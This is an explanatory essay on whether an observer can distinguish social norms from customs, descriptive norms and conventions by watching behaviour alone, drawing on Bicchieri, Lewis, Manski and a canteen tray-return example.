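# Telling social norms from shared preferences and mere regularities by observation alone

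## The question and the terms it needs

Social norms are the unwritten rules of a group, such as whom to greet, how much to tip and when to keep quiet. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists all study them, and all face the same difficulty. An observer can see people acting alike but can't see a norm. People may act alike because a norm requires it, because they have the same tastes, or because they copy one another. It is an open question how far someone who only watches can tell which.

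Nine in ten diners at a canteen might return their trays to a rack by the door for any of three reasons. Each may dislike mess and be willing to clear the table even if nobody else did. Each may be copying the others. Or each may believe that the other diners think one ought to return one's tray, and comply for that reason. An observer would see the same behavior in every case. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) begins with a similar scene. A visitor to a foreign cafeteria with no signs sees one person return a tray and another leave without doing so, then hears a third diner loudly scold the one who left.

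Singapore has a real version of the canteen. Diners were returning about 90 per cent of trays and crockery at the country's hawker centres (large public halls of food stalls), coffee shops and food courts when a minister was asked about the rate in parliament. In *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Tray and Crockery Return Rate*, Khor (2023) still hoped that more diners would join in, "to entrench this as a social norm". A high return rate is evidently different from a firm social norm, and explaining the difference requires some terms.

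### The terms

Writers in this field use the same words for different things. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), a modelling study, notes that the literature often blurs the line between conventions and social norms, and then uses the two terms interchangeably. This does no harm in a model of how a minority behaviour takes hold, but the question of why people behave as they do cannot be answered without the distinction. The most useful definitions for that question are in the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *Diagnosing Norms* (2016), which sorts patterns of behaviour by the reasons people have for following them.

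Her scheme rests on beliefs about other people. An *empirical expectation* is a belief about what others do or will do, such as the belief that most people here take their trays back. A *normative expectation* is a belief about what others think one ought to do, such as the belief that most people here think I should take mine back. A *personal normative belief*, by contrast, is a person's own view of what people ought to do. A diner can find the tray rule silly and still be sure that everyone else in the room believes in it.

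In this vocabulary, a "preference" is a disposition to choose and has little to do with liking. Bicchieri imagines someone who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it, and so prefers vanilla. Similarly, a diner who hates walking to the rack but does so every day prefers to return the tray. The preference is *conditional* if the diner has it only while holding certain expectations about others, and *unconditional* if the diner would keep it whatever others did or thought.

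A *shared preference* is a taste or need that many people have independently, such as a dislike of sitting among dirty plates, and a *custom* is the pattern it produces. In Bicchieri's example, everyone knows that other people put up umbrellas in the rain, but nobody puts one up for that reason. Likewise, if returning trays is a custom in the canteen, diners know that others return their trays, but this doesn't affect whether they return their own.

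A *descriptive norm* is a pattern that people prefer to follow on condition that others follow it, whatever those others think one ought to do. A diner follows one when they see many people heading for the rack, suppose that those people know how the place works, and join them. This is Bicchieri's usage. Elsewhere the phrase usually means what people commonly do. Tan and Ong use it in that sense, so they can say that observation reveals descriptive norms directly. It does not directly reveal them in Bicchieri's sense, because a custom and a descriptive norm may look identical from outside.

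A *convention* solves a coordination problem, in which people do better if their actions fit together and more than one way of fitting them together would work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives driving on the right as an example and contrasts it with eating and sleeping, which are equally widespread but are not conventions. Returning trays is a doubtful case, because one diner's tray reaches the rack whether or not anyone else's does. Keeping left in the narrow aisle that leads to the rack is a better example, because keeping right would work as well if everybody did it, and a diner who walks against the stream immediately collides with others. Bicchieri counts conventions among the descriptive norms. Philosophers still disagree about whether a convention also implies that people ought to follow it. David Lewis, whose 1969 book shaped the modern debate,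 argued that conventions tend to become norms. Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency does not make the "ought" part of what a convention is.

A *social norm*, again in Bicchieri's sense, is roughly a rule that enough people prefer to follow if others follow it and expect them to. If the tray rule is a social norm, the typical diner returns her tray because she believes that most others return theirs and think she ought to as well. Without those beliefs, she might well leave it on the table.

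A *sanction* is a reaction that rewards or penalises conduct. In the canteen, it might be a cleaner's thanks, a stare, a loud remark, or exclusion from a lunch group. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, point out that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it.

Some definitions of a norm refer only to behaviour, which would remove the problem. For the political scientist Robert Axelrod, writing in 1986, a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish them when they do not. Observing the behaviour and the punishment would then be enough to identify a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) objects that some norms carry no sanctions, and that people often keep to a norm where nobody could catch them breaking it. It adds that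 a purely behavioural account cannot distinguish rules of fairness from the collective habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning. Some norms also hardly show in behaviour. Among the Ik, whom Colin Turnbull described in 1972, starving hunters went out alone to avoid having to share their prey. An observer would have seen almost no sharing, even though a norm of sharing explains why they hunted alone.

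### What counts as observation alone

Observation alone means recording what people do without asking them questions or running an experiment. The record can still be detailed, showing who sits with whom, who glances around before leaving a tray, and who scolds whom. It may also include changes that the observer did not cause.

In Singapore, officers began to enforce tray return at hawker centres on 1 September 2021. The National Environment Agency's *Cleaner Tables In Hawker Centres And Coffeeshops* (2024) puts the return rate there at 65 per cent in the month before and 93 per cent in April 2024. A researcher who had been counting trays all along could have made this comparison without intervening. The rise is harder to explain, because the agency also put up educational materials, and from June 2023 repeat offenders faced fines or a court charge, so fear of the law is one possible cause.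 According to Lianhe Zaobao's *强制归还餐具见成效 回收率达94%* (2026), the rate has since held steady at 94 per cent, while written warnings fell from 2,984 in the first half of 2024 to 628 a year later and 52 in the first half of 2026. Successful deterrence would also reduce warnings, since diners who return their trays out of fear are not warned, so the decline does not show that diners no longer need the threat.

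In an experiment, the investigator makes the change. *Effects of eye images on everyday cooperative behavior* (Ernest-Jones, Nettle and Bateson, 2011) describes one in a café, where the researchers hung posters of faces in some periods and pictures of flowers in others. Ernest-Jones sat inconspicuously in a corner and recorded what customers did with their litter. Twice as many people cleaned up under the faces, according to Phys.org's *Eye see you* (2010). Nobody questioned the customers, and to them it was an ordinary lunch, but the study was not observation alone because the researchers decided when the faces went up. A passive observer would have had to wait for a similar change and then consider what else had changed with it.

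Asking people questions provides a different kind of evidence. CNA's *Public cleanliness satisfaction falls to 91%* (2026) reports a survey of 2,007 Singapore residents, more of whom now say they feel personally responsible for keeping shared spaces clean. This is a personal normative belief. To learn about normative expectations, an interviewer would have to ask what respondents believe other people think, a less natural question that general attitude surveys tend to omit.

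### What unlimited data would settle

Suppose the observer has counted trays for one lunch hour and estimates the return rate at 90 per cent, give or take a few points. A year of counting would shrink the margin of error to almost nothing but would not help her learn why people return their trays, since a dislike of mess, a habit of copying and a belief about what others require can each produce a steady 90 per cent. Explanations that predict exactly the same data of a given kind are *observationally equivalent* for data of that kind. A fact is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would settle it, given stated assumptions.

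The economist Charles Manski has spent much of his career on this distinction. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, separates the uncertainty due to a limited sample from the uncertainty that would remain however large the sample. His leading example is close to the canteen. Members of a group tend to behave alike, either because they feel pressure to conform to the group's norms or because similar people in similar surroundings act similarly, and observing their behaviour is not enough to tell which. He calls this the reflection problem, after a person and a mirror image that move together. Someone who knew nothing about optics could watch them forever without learning whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

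Solving the puzzle of the mirror takes knowledge of optics, which comes from outside the record. In the canteen, the observer likewise needs assumptions about people that the record doesn't supply. If she assumes that no one minds a dirty table, she can rule out dislike of mess as the explanation, but her conclusion is then only as good as that assumption. Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

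Choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not reliably solve the problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. In the canteen, it is also not obvious which explanation is simplest. A taste for tidiness involves no beliefs about other people, but it has to arise separately in nine out of ten diners.

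Identification comes in degrees, so data that cannot single out one explanation may still exclude some of the others. The limit also depends on the kind of data. An observer with counts from a crowded room may learn more from an afternoon of counts in a nearly empty room than from another year in the crowded one.

### Whether a norm exists and what it requires

An observer of the canteen may want to know whether it has a norm about trays and, if so, what that norm requires. These questions are easily confused, but evidence that answers one may not answer the other. If a stranger glares at a diner who is walking away from a littered table, some rule is probably in force, but it could be a rule about trays, about spilt food, or against leaving a mess when others are waiting for a seat. Conversely, the observer may know exactly what a rule would require ("return your tray after eating") without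 knowing whether anyone in this canteen holds to it.

Researchers usually fix one question in order to study the other. Tan and Ong gave people the content of a possible norm, that people should return their trays after eating, and asked how likely it was that the norm existed. *NormGym* (2026), which tests how well AI agents learn the norms of simulated communities, does the reverse. A norm is always in force, and a newcomer has to work out what it is from the other agents' behaviour and from public sanctions. The 50 norms govern access to places, how an individual carries out a task, coordination among several agents, and the sharing of resources. Some make the use of a door or seat depend on social group, and others set the order in which agents may claim seats. Compliant behaviour narrows the list of candidate rules, while a sanction is more direct evidence of what the community forbids.

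A rule's content can be hard to pin down even when the rule is public and backed by law. The National Environment Agency put up notices at every hawker centre explaining which crockery diners should return and which they should leave to stall assistants or cleaners. It also exempts people who cannot clear their own tables, such as frail elderly people and children. An observer who sees only the trays cannot tell whether a diner who left one behind was exempt or broke the rule.

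### What turns on the answer

A learner who has to fit in, whether a new employee, a child or a machine, will make some needless trips to the rack after mistaking a custom for a norm. Mistaking a norm for a custom may offend people without the learner knowing why, and can lead to hostility or exclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who enters an honest community and keeps breaking its rules of honesty can expect the same treatment. Copying the majority avoids both mistakes as long as nothing changes, but it can fail when something does, because the three explanations then predict different conduct.

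| Why the diner returns the tray | Others stop returning theirs | Nobody is looking | A newcomer leaves a tray behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes mess | Carries on | Carries on | May mind the mess, but sees no broken rule |
| Does what the others do | Stops | Carries on while still believing that others do | Has no complaint; may follow suit if many do it |
| Believes the others think one ought to | Stops once the expectations fade | May leave the tray, if only fear of reproach was at work | May frown, object or tell others |

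These are tendencies, and some cells separate the explanations better than others. If returns collapse after a few regulars give up, a simple dislike of mess looks unlikely, but copying and a social norm both remain possible. In the Encyclopedia's example of an honest community, a norm collapses in the same way. Once enough thieves have moved in, people stop expecting honesty from one another and lose their reason to be honest themselves.

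How people behave when alone is more informative if it differs from how they behave in company. Bicchieri observes that a person who supports a norm tends to comply even without any prospect of punishment, while a person who is indifferent to it will not. Returning a tray in private is therefore compatible with everything in the table, but leaving it behind counts against a dislike of mess. Leaving it does not prove that there is a norm, since some people copy others in order to belong, and they too may stop when no one can see them.

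A diner may tell the newcomer to clear up the tray because she believes in a rule or because she cannot stand mess. Only a believer in the rule should treat its breach as an offence, but the request alone does not show which reason she has. Tan and Ong allow for this by giving the onlooker in their model a personal wish about the tray alongside any norm.

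## How expectations separate norms from customs and preferences

Two diners may carry their trays to the rack every day, one because she hates mess and the other because she thinks the people around her expect it. Different things would make them stop, and Bicchieri bases her typology of norms on that difference. *The Rules We Live By* (Bicchieri 2006) gives the most exact version of the typology, and *Diagnosing Norms* simplifies the definitions for use in the field.

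### The conditions for a social norm

The 2006 definition concerns a rule, a type of situation and a population. The situation must be a mixed-motive game, in which people can gain by acting together but each has some reason to act otherwise. Keeping tables clean is an example, since every diner benefits from clean tables but most would rather not walk to the rack. The rule is a social norm in the population if enough of its members meet two conditions.

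One condition for following a norm is *contingency*, which means that the person knows the rule exists and applies to situations of this type. A norm of revenge, for example, usually covers members of a kinship group and does not apply when a death was provably an accident. A diner who regularly clears her table is not following a tray rule if she has never heard of one.

The other is a *conditional preference*, meaning that the person prefers to conform provided she holds both an empirical and a normative expectation. The empirical expectation, clause (a), is that enough people conform. The normative expectation has two versions. Under clause (b), she believes that enough people expect her to conform. Under clause (b′), she believes that they expect it, would prefer it, and may sanction her conduct. The definition includes both because people differ. Some diners accept that the others are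 entitled to expect a clear table, so (b) is enough for them. Others comply only because they fear a reproach or want to please, so they need (b′). These diners only have to believe that enough people might punish a breach, even if nobody does.

In clause (b), Bicchieri uses "expect" to mean that others think a person has an obligation, not just that they predict what she will do. Someone who has cleared her tray for a year may believe that the regulars predict she will do it again without believing that they think she is obliged to. *Diagnosing Norms* makes this explicit and excludes the "ought" of prudence. Friends may think that someone ought to diet for his health, but they would not consider punishing him for eating badly.

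The later version also replaces the population with a *reference network*, the people whose actions and opinions matter to the person choosing. They may be far away, and she may be wrong about them. Characters in the television series *The Sopranos* model themselves on how they think Italians live, and find out late that modern Italians live differently. An observer who recorded only their neighbours in New Jersey would miss the people they were trying to imitate.

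Neither version specifies how many people are "enough". Each person has her own threshold, and her conduct depends on whether she believes it has been met.

### Norms that nobody follows

A norm's *conditional followers* are the people who know the rule and would prefer to conform if they held the right expectations. Its *actual followers* are the conditional followers who hold those expectations and therefore prefer to conform. A norm exists if it has enough conditional followers, and a population follows it if it has enough actual followers. A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it.

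Suppose that every diner in a canteen would return her tray if she thought that the others returned theirs and believed diners should. On opening day a group of tourists leave their trays on the tables, so each diner concludes that nobody there returns trays, and the rack stays empty. The rack in the canteen next door is also empty, but those diners would leave their trays on the tables whatever they believed about one another. Under the definition, only the first canteen has a norm of returning trays, even though a record of returned trays would be the same for both.

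Under this definition, a person follows a social norm only if she would not want to conform if she believed that others did not conform or did not expect her to. A record of behavior does not show this, because it covers only what people did given the expectations they actually had. The people themselves may not know how they would respond to different expectations. *The Rules We Live By* treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which may operate without conscious thought. A man who always tells the truth may never have considered what he would do among habitual liars, and may discover only on reflection that he would start lying too.

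### Four players in a prisoner's dilemma

*The Rules We Live By* uses a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to show how following a norm differs from other motives for cooperating. Two players each choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the cooperator nothing. These are sums of money, and players may care about other things. In the table below, the first letter is the player's own choice, so DC means defecting against a partner who cooperates. The last three columns follow from the rankings.

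| Player | Ranking, best to worst | Expects the partner to cooperate | Expects the partner to defect | Must choose between CD and DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | DC, CC, DD, CD | Defects | Defects | DC |
| Benevolent | CC, DD, CD, DC | Cooperates | Defects | CD |
| Altruistic | CD, CC, DD, DC | Cooperates | Cooperates | CD |
| Norm follower | CC, DD, DC, CD | Cooperates | Defects | DC |

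The narrowly self-interested player wants only money, and defecting pays more whatever her partner does. The benevolent player values her partner's welfare as well as her own, and would rather be exploited than exploit someone if the cost is small. The altruist cares only about her partner, and her ranking is based on the assumption that the partner is self-interested. The norm follower's ranking holds when she has the expectations that support a norm of cooperation.

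Someone who cooperates with an apparently cooperative partner could be benevolent, altruistic or following a norm. If the partner defects, only the altruist keeps cooperating. The benevolent player and the norm follower behave like each other in both situations, so conditional cooperation (cooperating when one expects others to) is not enough to show that a norm is at work.

The canteen example includes two types of diner that are not among Bicchieri's four. A diner who simply dislikes mess would "cooperate" whatever the others did, like the altruist, but without any concern for the others' welfare. A diner who likes to do what everyone else does would cooperate when the others did and defect when they defected, just as a norm follower would.

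Bicchieri proposes an experiment to distinguish benevolent players from norm followers. The experimenter first finds people who cooperate whenever they expect their partner to, then tells them that the partner will choose next and must do the opposite of whatever they do. They must then choose between cooperating and being exploited, or defecting and exploiting the partner. A benevolent person should accept being exploited if the loss is not too large, while someone who cooperates only because of a norm has no reason to. The test is limited because a person can be both benevolent and a norm follower, in which case the two preference rankings coincide. It also requires an investigator to measure expectations and remove two of the four outcomes, and either is rarely possible in everyday life.

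Bicchieri also expresses the norm follower's motive as a formula, restated in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso 2020). A player's utility is her material payoff minus a penalty. The penalty is the largest loss that a breach of the norm inflicts on another player, multiplied by a number *k* that measures how much she cares about the norm. With the payoffs above, defecting against a cooperator earns her 4 but lowers her partner's payoff from 3 to 0, so her utility is 4 − 3*k*, compared with 3 for cooperating. She cooperates if *k* is greater than one third. Against a partner who defects, she does better to defect however large *k* is. An observer who sees her defect once therefore cannot tell whether she cares little about the norm or expected her partner to break it.

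If both players care enough about the norm, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. It then has two *Nash equilibria*, outcomes in which neither player would gain by changing only their own choice. In one, both cooperate, and in the other, both defect. A norm follower does not know whether her partner is another norm follower or a self-interested player. She cooperates if she thinks her partner is likely enough to be a norm follower, and lowers that estimate when a partner defects. Bicchieri uses this to explain why cooperation in repeated experiments starts high and drops steeply once some players defect. But benevolent players would produce the same pattern, because they also prefer mutual defection to being exploited.

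Some economic models explain cooperation by *social preferences*, such as a stable dislike of unequal outcomes. Bicchieri and Sontuoso warn against confusing these with social norms. A person who dislikes inequality will divide a sum fairly whatever others do or think, while a norm follower's fairness depends on her expectations. If most people in a group shared this dislike, equal division would be a custom.

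### Customs, fashions and the side of the road

Wearing winter clothing, like using an umbrella, is a custom in Bicchieri's scheme. When she taught at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, many computer students walked through the snow in T-shirts, shorts and flip-flops. The rest of the campus found them odd and kept their coats on, although seeing the students may have changed what her colleagues expected others to wear.

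Fashions are descriptive norms, and followers look to the people in their reference network. According to Bicchieri, women buy very high heels to be fashionable, not for comfort, and they expect other women in that network to wear them too. A young woman in Philadelphia probably does not care what women wear in New Orleans. Nobody requires the shoes or reproaches a woman who goes without them. A few women in flat shoes will not end the fashion unless they are trendsetters.

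High heels spread by imitation. The celebrity or fashionable friend a woman copies doesn't expect her to, and may not know she exists. Drivers, by contrast, need their expectations to match. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right by government order. The change went smoothly, presumably, as Bicchieri says, because nobody wanted to stay on the left while expecting everyone else to be on the right. But the law changed the same day, so we can't tell from the smooth switch alone how much drivers cared about the law and how much about oncoming cars.

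People follow moral convictions, like customs, for reasons that don't depend on what others do. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, uses excuses to illustrate how moral convictions differ from social norms. A person who has not paid his dues can reasonably say that nobody else pays, but few would accept a soldier's plea that he killed prisoners because his comrades did. People make such excuses without being interviewed, so a passive record may contain them, but they are weak evidence about any one speaker, who may pick whichever excuse will work.

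| Pattern | Expectations it depends on | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | None | Umbrellas in the rain | The need disappears, or people find a better way to meet it |
| Descriptive norm that spreads by imitation | Empirical, in one direction | High heels | People come to believe that those they copy have stopped |
| Convention | Empirical, and mutual | Driving on the right | Everyone comes to expect a different solution at the same time |
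| Social norm | Empirical and normative | Returning a favour | Enough people lose either expectation |
| Moral rule | None, in principle | Not harming people without reason | People change their convictions |

The last column describes what would happen if the explanation were correct, but actual change is often messier. A custom can be hard to abandon because its replacement requires cooperation. Where there are no latrines, defecating in the open meets each person's need whatever others do. Latrines bring their full health benefit only if nearly everyone uses them and somebody maintains them. A village that makes the change therefore needs expectations that the old custom didn't depend on.

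Telling people that most of their neighbours secretly dislike a social norm may not be enough to end it. According to *Diagnosing Norms*, they have to believe the information and trust that the others will change, since whoever abandons the norm first may still be punished.

### Lewis on convention

Lewis's account of convention is stricter than Bicchieri's. A regularity is a convention in a population if, in almost every instance of a recurring situation, almost everyone

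1. conforms to it;
2. expects almost everyone else to conform;
3. has approximately the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
4. prefers that any one more person conform, given that almost everyone does;
5. would prefer that any one more person conform to some alternative regularity, if almost everyone conformed to that instead.

All of this must also be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The fifth clause reflects the fact that conventions are arbitrary. Before 1967, a Swedish driver wanted everyone to drive on the left, but would have wanted everyone to drive on the right if that had been the practice. Umbrella use fails this clause because there is no other way of dealing with rain that people would adopt just because others had.

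*The Rules We Live By* keeps Lewis's idea that conventions solve coordination problems, but drops some of his requirements. Once a convention exists, each person only has to expect the others to conform, and common knowledge is unnecessary. Bicchieri also doubts that followers always want everyone else to conform, as Lewis's fourth clause implies. A trader on a stock exchange floor signals with her fingers how many shares she wants. She needs the system to exist, but doesn't mind if another trader makes up his own signals, since only he will lose. Drivers do mind if someone ignores the rules of the road, because that endangers other people. When breaking a convention harms others, people start to blame those who break it, and Bicchieri expects such conventions to turn into social norms.

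For both Bicchieri and Lewis, a convention exists only if people conform to it, whereas a social norm in Bicchieri's sense may exist even if nobody follows it. An observer can therefore confirm the regularity that a convention requires, but learns less about what people would prefer if the alternative were in use, unless the population switches to it, which is rare.

### Norms as shared attitudes

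Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood offer a rival account in their 2013 book *Explaining Norms*. They hold that a principle is a norm within a group if a significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes that correspond to it, and a significant proportion know that this is so. Normative attitudes include judging that one must do something, demanding it of others, and disapproving of those who fail to do it. On this account, a norm can exist without any particular behaviour or any wish to comply.

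Henderson (2014), in *Book Review*, describes a book's example of imaginary friends who meet for lunch at noon at Imelda's Inn, though another time or place would have suited them as well. They loathe rules, would enjoy lunch less if anyone felt obliged to come, and don't criticise a friend who stays away. Because they lack the attitudes that would make the lunches a norm, the lunches are only a convention. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, had already argued that neither is a kind of the other. According to their abstract, conventions mainly help people coordinate, while norms mainly make people accountable to one another.

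Lewis's account explains why the friends keep turning up, which the attitude-based account does not try to do. But Lewis's account does not cover the book's imaginary Moldovans. Most of them judge that one ought not to urinate in public swimming pools and disapprove of anyone who does, yet most do it themselves, feel guilty and hide it, so an observer at the poolside would probably see no sign of any of this. Because the Moldovans do not regularly refrain, they cannot have a convention of refraining, but Brennan and his co-authors conclude that they still have a norm.

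The Moldovans are less clearly a problem for Bicchieri. Gaus (2014), reviewing the book *Explaining Norms*, adds that each Moldovan wrongly believes that the others comply, so they hold the empirical expectation that her definition requires. They seem to lack the conditional preference, since they hold the expectations and still do not comply. Bicchieri could call this weakness of will, which she says can make people break norms they approve of. That reply is plausible for an occasional lapse but less so when most people lapse habitually.

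A sharper case against Bicchieri's account concerns the Philanthropians, an invented people who judge that everyone must give half their income to feed the poor and disapprove of anyone who gives less. None of them wants to give, whatever the others do, and they spend the money on luxuries. They have a norm of giving on the attitude-based account, but not on Bicchieri's, because there are no conditional followers. Henderson doubts that the case is coherent, since it is hard to disapprove of what others do with their money while not caring what they do with it. Still, the example shows that the accounts differ over a rule that a group sincerely preaches but that none of its members would follow under any expectations. Such a rule is a norm only on the attitude-based account.

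The book also argues that conditional preferences are not sufficient for a norm. In its example, the Chastians publicly uphold chastity, but many of them secretly have a conditional preference for a much less chaste code. On the conditional-preference account, the secret code would apparently be their norm. However, the book's summary of Bicchieri's definition, as Henderson reports it, omits the contingency condition, which requires people to know that the rule exists and applies. *The Rules We Live By* treats this shared awareness as part of what makes a rule a norm. A code that each person imagines in private arguably fails this condition.

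The attitude-based account has more trouble with cases in which people misjudge one another. *The Rules We Live By* describes women who wear a veil although most of them dislike it and do not think that one ought to. Each sees the others veiled, infers that they are religiously committed, and concludes that they expect her to wear one too. Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for cases like this, in which people privately agree but each believes that she is the exception. *Diagnosing Norms* describes an extreme version in which every member of a group believes that all the others think one ought to follow the norm, when most of them do not. Bicchieri's definition counts this as a social norm because it requires only that people have the expectations, not that the expectations be true. The attitude-based account requires people to know that the attitudes are widespread, which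 they cannot know if it is false. If too few people hold the attitudes, there is no norm on that account, even though everyone feels the pressure and complies. The women also misjudged one another's reasons when they inferred them from conduct, despite knowing the community from inside.

Real data can suggest such a gap without proving it. *Diagnosing Norms* reproduces UNICEF figures on female genital cutting among women aged 15 to 49. In Burkina Faso in 2006, 72.5 per cent had undergone it and 11.1 per cent supported it. In Chad in 2004, the figures were 44.9 and 49.4 per cent. The surveys asked women about their own attitudes but not what they believed other women thought. The gap in Burkina Faso might reflect pluralistic ignorance, pressure to continue a practice everyone knew was unpopular, or a practice so familiar that nobody considered an alternative. Most of the cutting also took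 place years before the survey, when opinion may have been different.

Gaus thinks the book gives the invented peoples too much weight. These examples test whether a definition matches how English speakers use the word "norm", and an explanatory model need not match that usage in every case. He would judge Bicchieri's account by its predictions, which he thinks experiments have supported. The choice of account still matters to someone trying to identify norms by observation, because it determines what the behaviour has to be evidence of. Bicchieri's account requires evidence that people are disposed to change their conduct when expectations change, while the attitude-based account requires evidence of shared judgements, which people may express in disapproval even if they never act on them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) propose a third account, which bases norms on processes of communication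 within the group.

### When one practice has several explanations

These definitions work most neatly when everyone in a group acts for the same reason, but people follow many practices for a mix of reasons. Regular handwashing protects the person who does it, so she has a reason to wash regardless of what others do or think. It also protects others, and someone who is already ill or immune may wash mainly because others do and think she should. Some philosophers therefore object that a single practice can be both a custom and a social norm, with each explaining part of the behaviour.

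Under Bicchieri's 2006 definition, a rule is always a norm for a particular population, so the same rule may be a norm in one population and not in another. Casual dress on Fridays is a fashion that employees at one firm are free to ignore, while a dress code in a Los Angeles gang can be a sign of loyalty that members enforce with punishment. *Diagnosing Norms* similarly compares two groups that marry off their daughters at puberty. Both are under intense social pressure, but one also believes that its religion commands early marriage. The practices look identical, yet a programme that changed beliefs about schooling and safety might succeed in one group and fail in the other.

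The definition also allows for some mixtures within a population. It requires a sufficiently large group of conditional followers, but other people may do the same thing for their own reasons. Since it refers to types of situation, a person can have an unconditional preference for washing her hands when she is at risk and a conditional one when she is not. An observer would then have to treat healthy and sick people as in different situations, which is possible only if the observer can tell who is sick.

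The definition doesn't measure how much of a practice the norm explains. Imagine two canteens with a hundred diners each, of whom ninety return their trays. In one, seventy do so because they dislike mess and twenty because of what they believe about the others. In the other, the numbers are reversed. If all those beliefs disappeared, returns would fall to seventy in the first canteen and twenty in the second. Bicchieri leaves it to empirical study whether twenty conditional followers are enough for a social norm, and adds that the answer may vary from norm to norm. For many purposes, knowing how many diners act for each reason is more useful than knowing whether the practice counts as a social norm.

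An individual diner can also have both motives, each strong enough on its own. She may dislike mess enough to return her tray whatever she believes about the others, so by the counterfactual test she is not a conditional follower. Yet if she stopped minding mess, she would still return it because she believes in the norm.

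## Why one record of behaviour fits several explanations

An observer could watch that diner return her tray every day for a year and learn nothing about her motive. Bicchieri thinks this problem is general, and uses it to argue that behaviour alone cannot define a norm. Economists and computer scientists have stated the same problem mathematically, so it is possible to say how much a record of behaviour leaves undetermined.

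### The case against purely behavioural definitions

In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri distinguishes the habit of brushing her teeth from rules of fairness by what each depends on. She brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to do so, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. A log of brushed teeth and agreed salaries would show both regularities, but not that only one of them depends on what she expects of others.

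Prohibitions are even harder to identify, because when people obey them there is nothing to record. Bicchieri's examples are rules against staring at a passer-by and against touching people one is not close to during a conversation. If a visitor never sees anyone do these things, a rule may forbid them, or people may not want to do them. In the canteen, nobody sings, stands on a chair or eats from a stranger's plate. The observer's count for each is zero, even if a rule forbids only some of these acts. Bicchieri concludes that an observer can't tell why an act is missing without finding out what people believe and expect. She adds that foreigners usually learn such rules slowly, by trial and error.

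Behaviour can also mislead observers about how many people comply with a norm. Some people pay lip service to a norm in public and break it in private. Where a norm forbids sex before marriage, neighbours see only the consequences of breaking it, such as teenage pregnancies, which couples who take precautions avoid. Neighbours may therefore keep believing that nearly everyone complies, and an outsider who relies on the same signs will make the same mistake. A norm can also shape conduct that seems unrelated to it. The Ik had a norm of returning favours. Besides hunting alone, they mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help that they would later have to repay. Few observers would infer the norm from these repairs.

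Customs and descriptive norms are hard to tell apart even when nobody hides anything. *Diagnosing Norms* warns that they "may look identical" to an observer. In its example, portfolio managers tend to make similar investments, which can be mistaken for coordination. Bicchieri attributes the similarity to imitation, because a manager who loses money along with everyone else looks less foolish. But managers who read the same reports and reasoned alike, without considering their rivals, would also make similar investments, and their behaviour would be closer to a custom.

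Behaviour often doesn't reveal people's motives, but Bicchieri argues that the motives still matter, and not only to policymakers. She considers a player who cooperates in a one-shot game. Economists who treat a preference as a summary of choices would say that the player has revealed a preference for taking other people's welfare into account, and would ask no further. Experiments have repeatedly shown that people depart from narrow self-interest, but have not shown why.

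This is a good reason to want the distinction, but it doesn't help the observer draw it, and the tests Bicchieri proposes are experiments. A behavioural definition would not help either, because the observer could call a 90 per cent return rate a norm and still not know what sustained it.

### Three explanations of the same 90 per cent

An invented model of the canteen shows how complete the overlap can be. It uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and log-odds of 2.2 mean a chance of 90 per cent. Suppose that a diner's log-odds of returning her tray are

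b + J·m + L·m·n

Here *b* is her private taste for returning it, which is negative if she would rather not. *m* is the share of diners she expects to return theirs, and *n* is the share she expects to think that one ought to. *J* measures how much she wants to do what others do, and *L* measures how much the norm matters to her. The last term multiplies *m* by *n* because Bicchieri's definition requires both expectations, so the norm has no effect on her if either is zero.

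Suppose every diner expects 90 per cent of the others to return their trays and 90 per cent to think people ought to, so *m* and *n* are both 0.9.

| Explanation | b | J | L | Log-odds | Trays returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 90% |
| Descriptive norm | −1.4 | 4 | 0 | −1.4 + 3.6 = 2.2 | 90% |
| Social norm | −1.85 | 0 | 5 | −1.85 + 4.05 = 2.2 | 90% |

Only the diners who follow the custom like returning their trays. The others would rather leave them, and would do so more often if *m* or *n* fell. But while the expectations stay the same, all three groups behave the same way. The expectation about conduct is correct, since 90 per cent of diners do return their trays, so nobody has a reason from daily experience to revise it.

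More data will not help the observer choose between the three explanations. If the observer records a thousand diners and 900 return their trays, the probability of that exact sequence is 0.9^900 × 0.1^100 under all three. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the relative probability of two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. An observer who starts out thinking a custom is twice as likely as a social norm will therefore still think so after watching a million diners.

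Nor are these the only candidates. Any values that satisfy

b + 0.9·J + 0.81·L = 2.2

fit equally well, and one equation cannot fix three unknowns. With *b* at −1.13, *J* at 1 and *L* at 3, for example, the diners mildly dislike the walk to the rack, like to do what others do, and also feel the pull of a norm. They too return 90 per cent of their trays.

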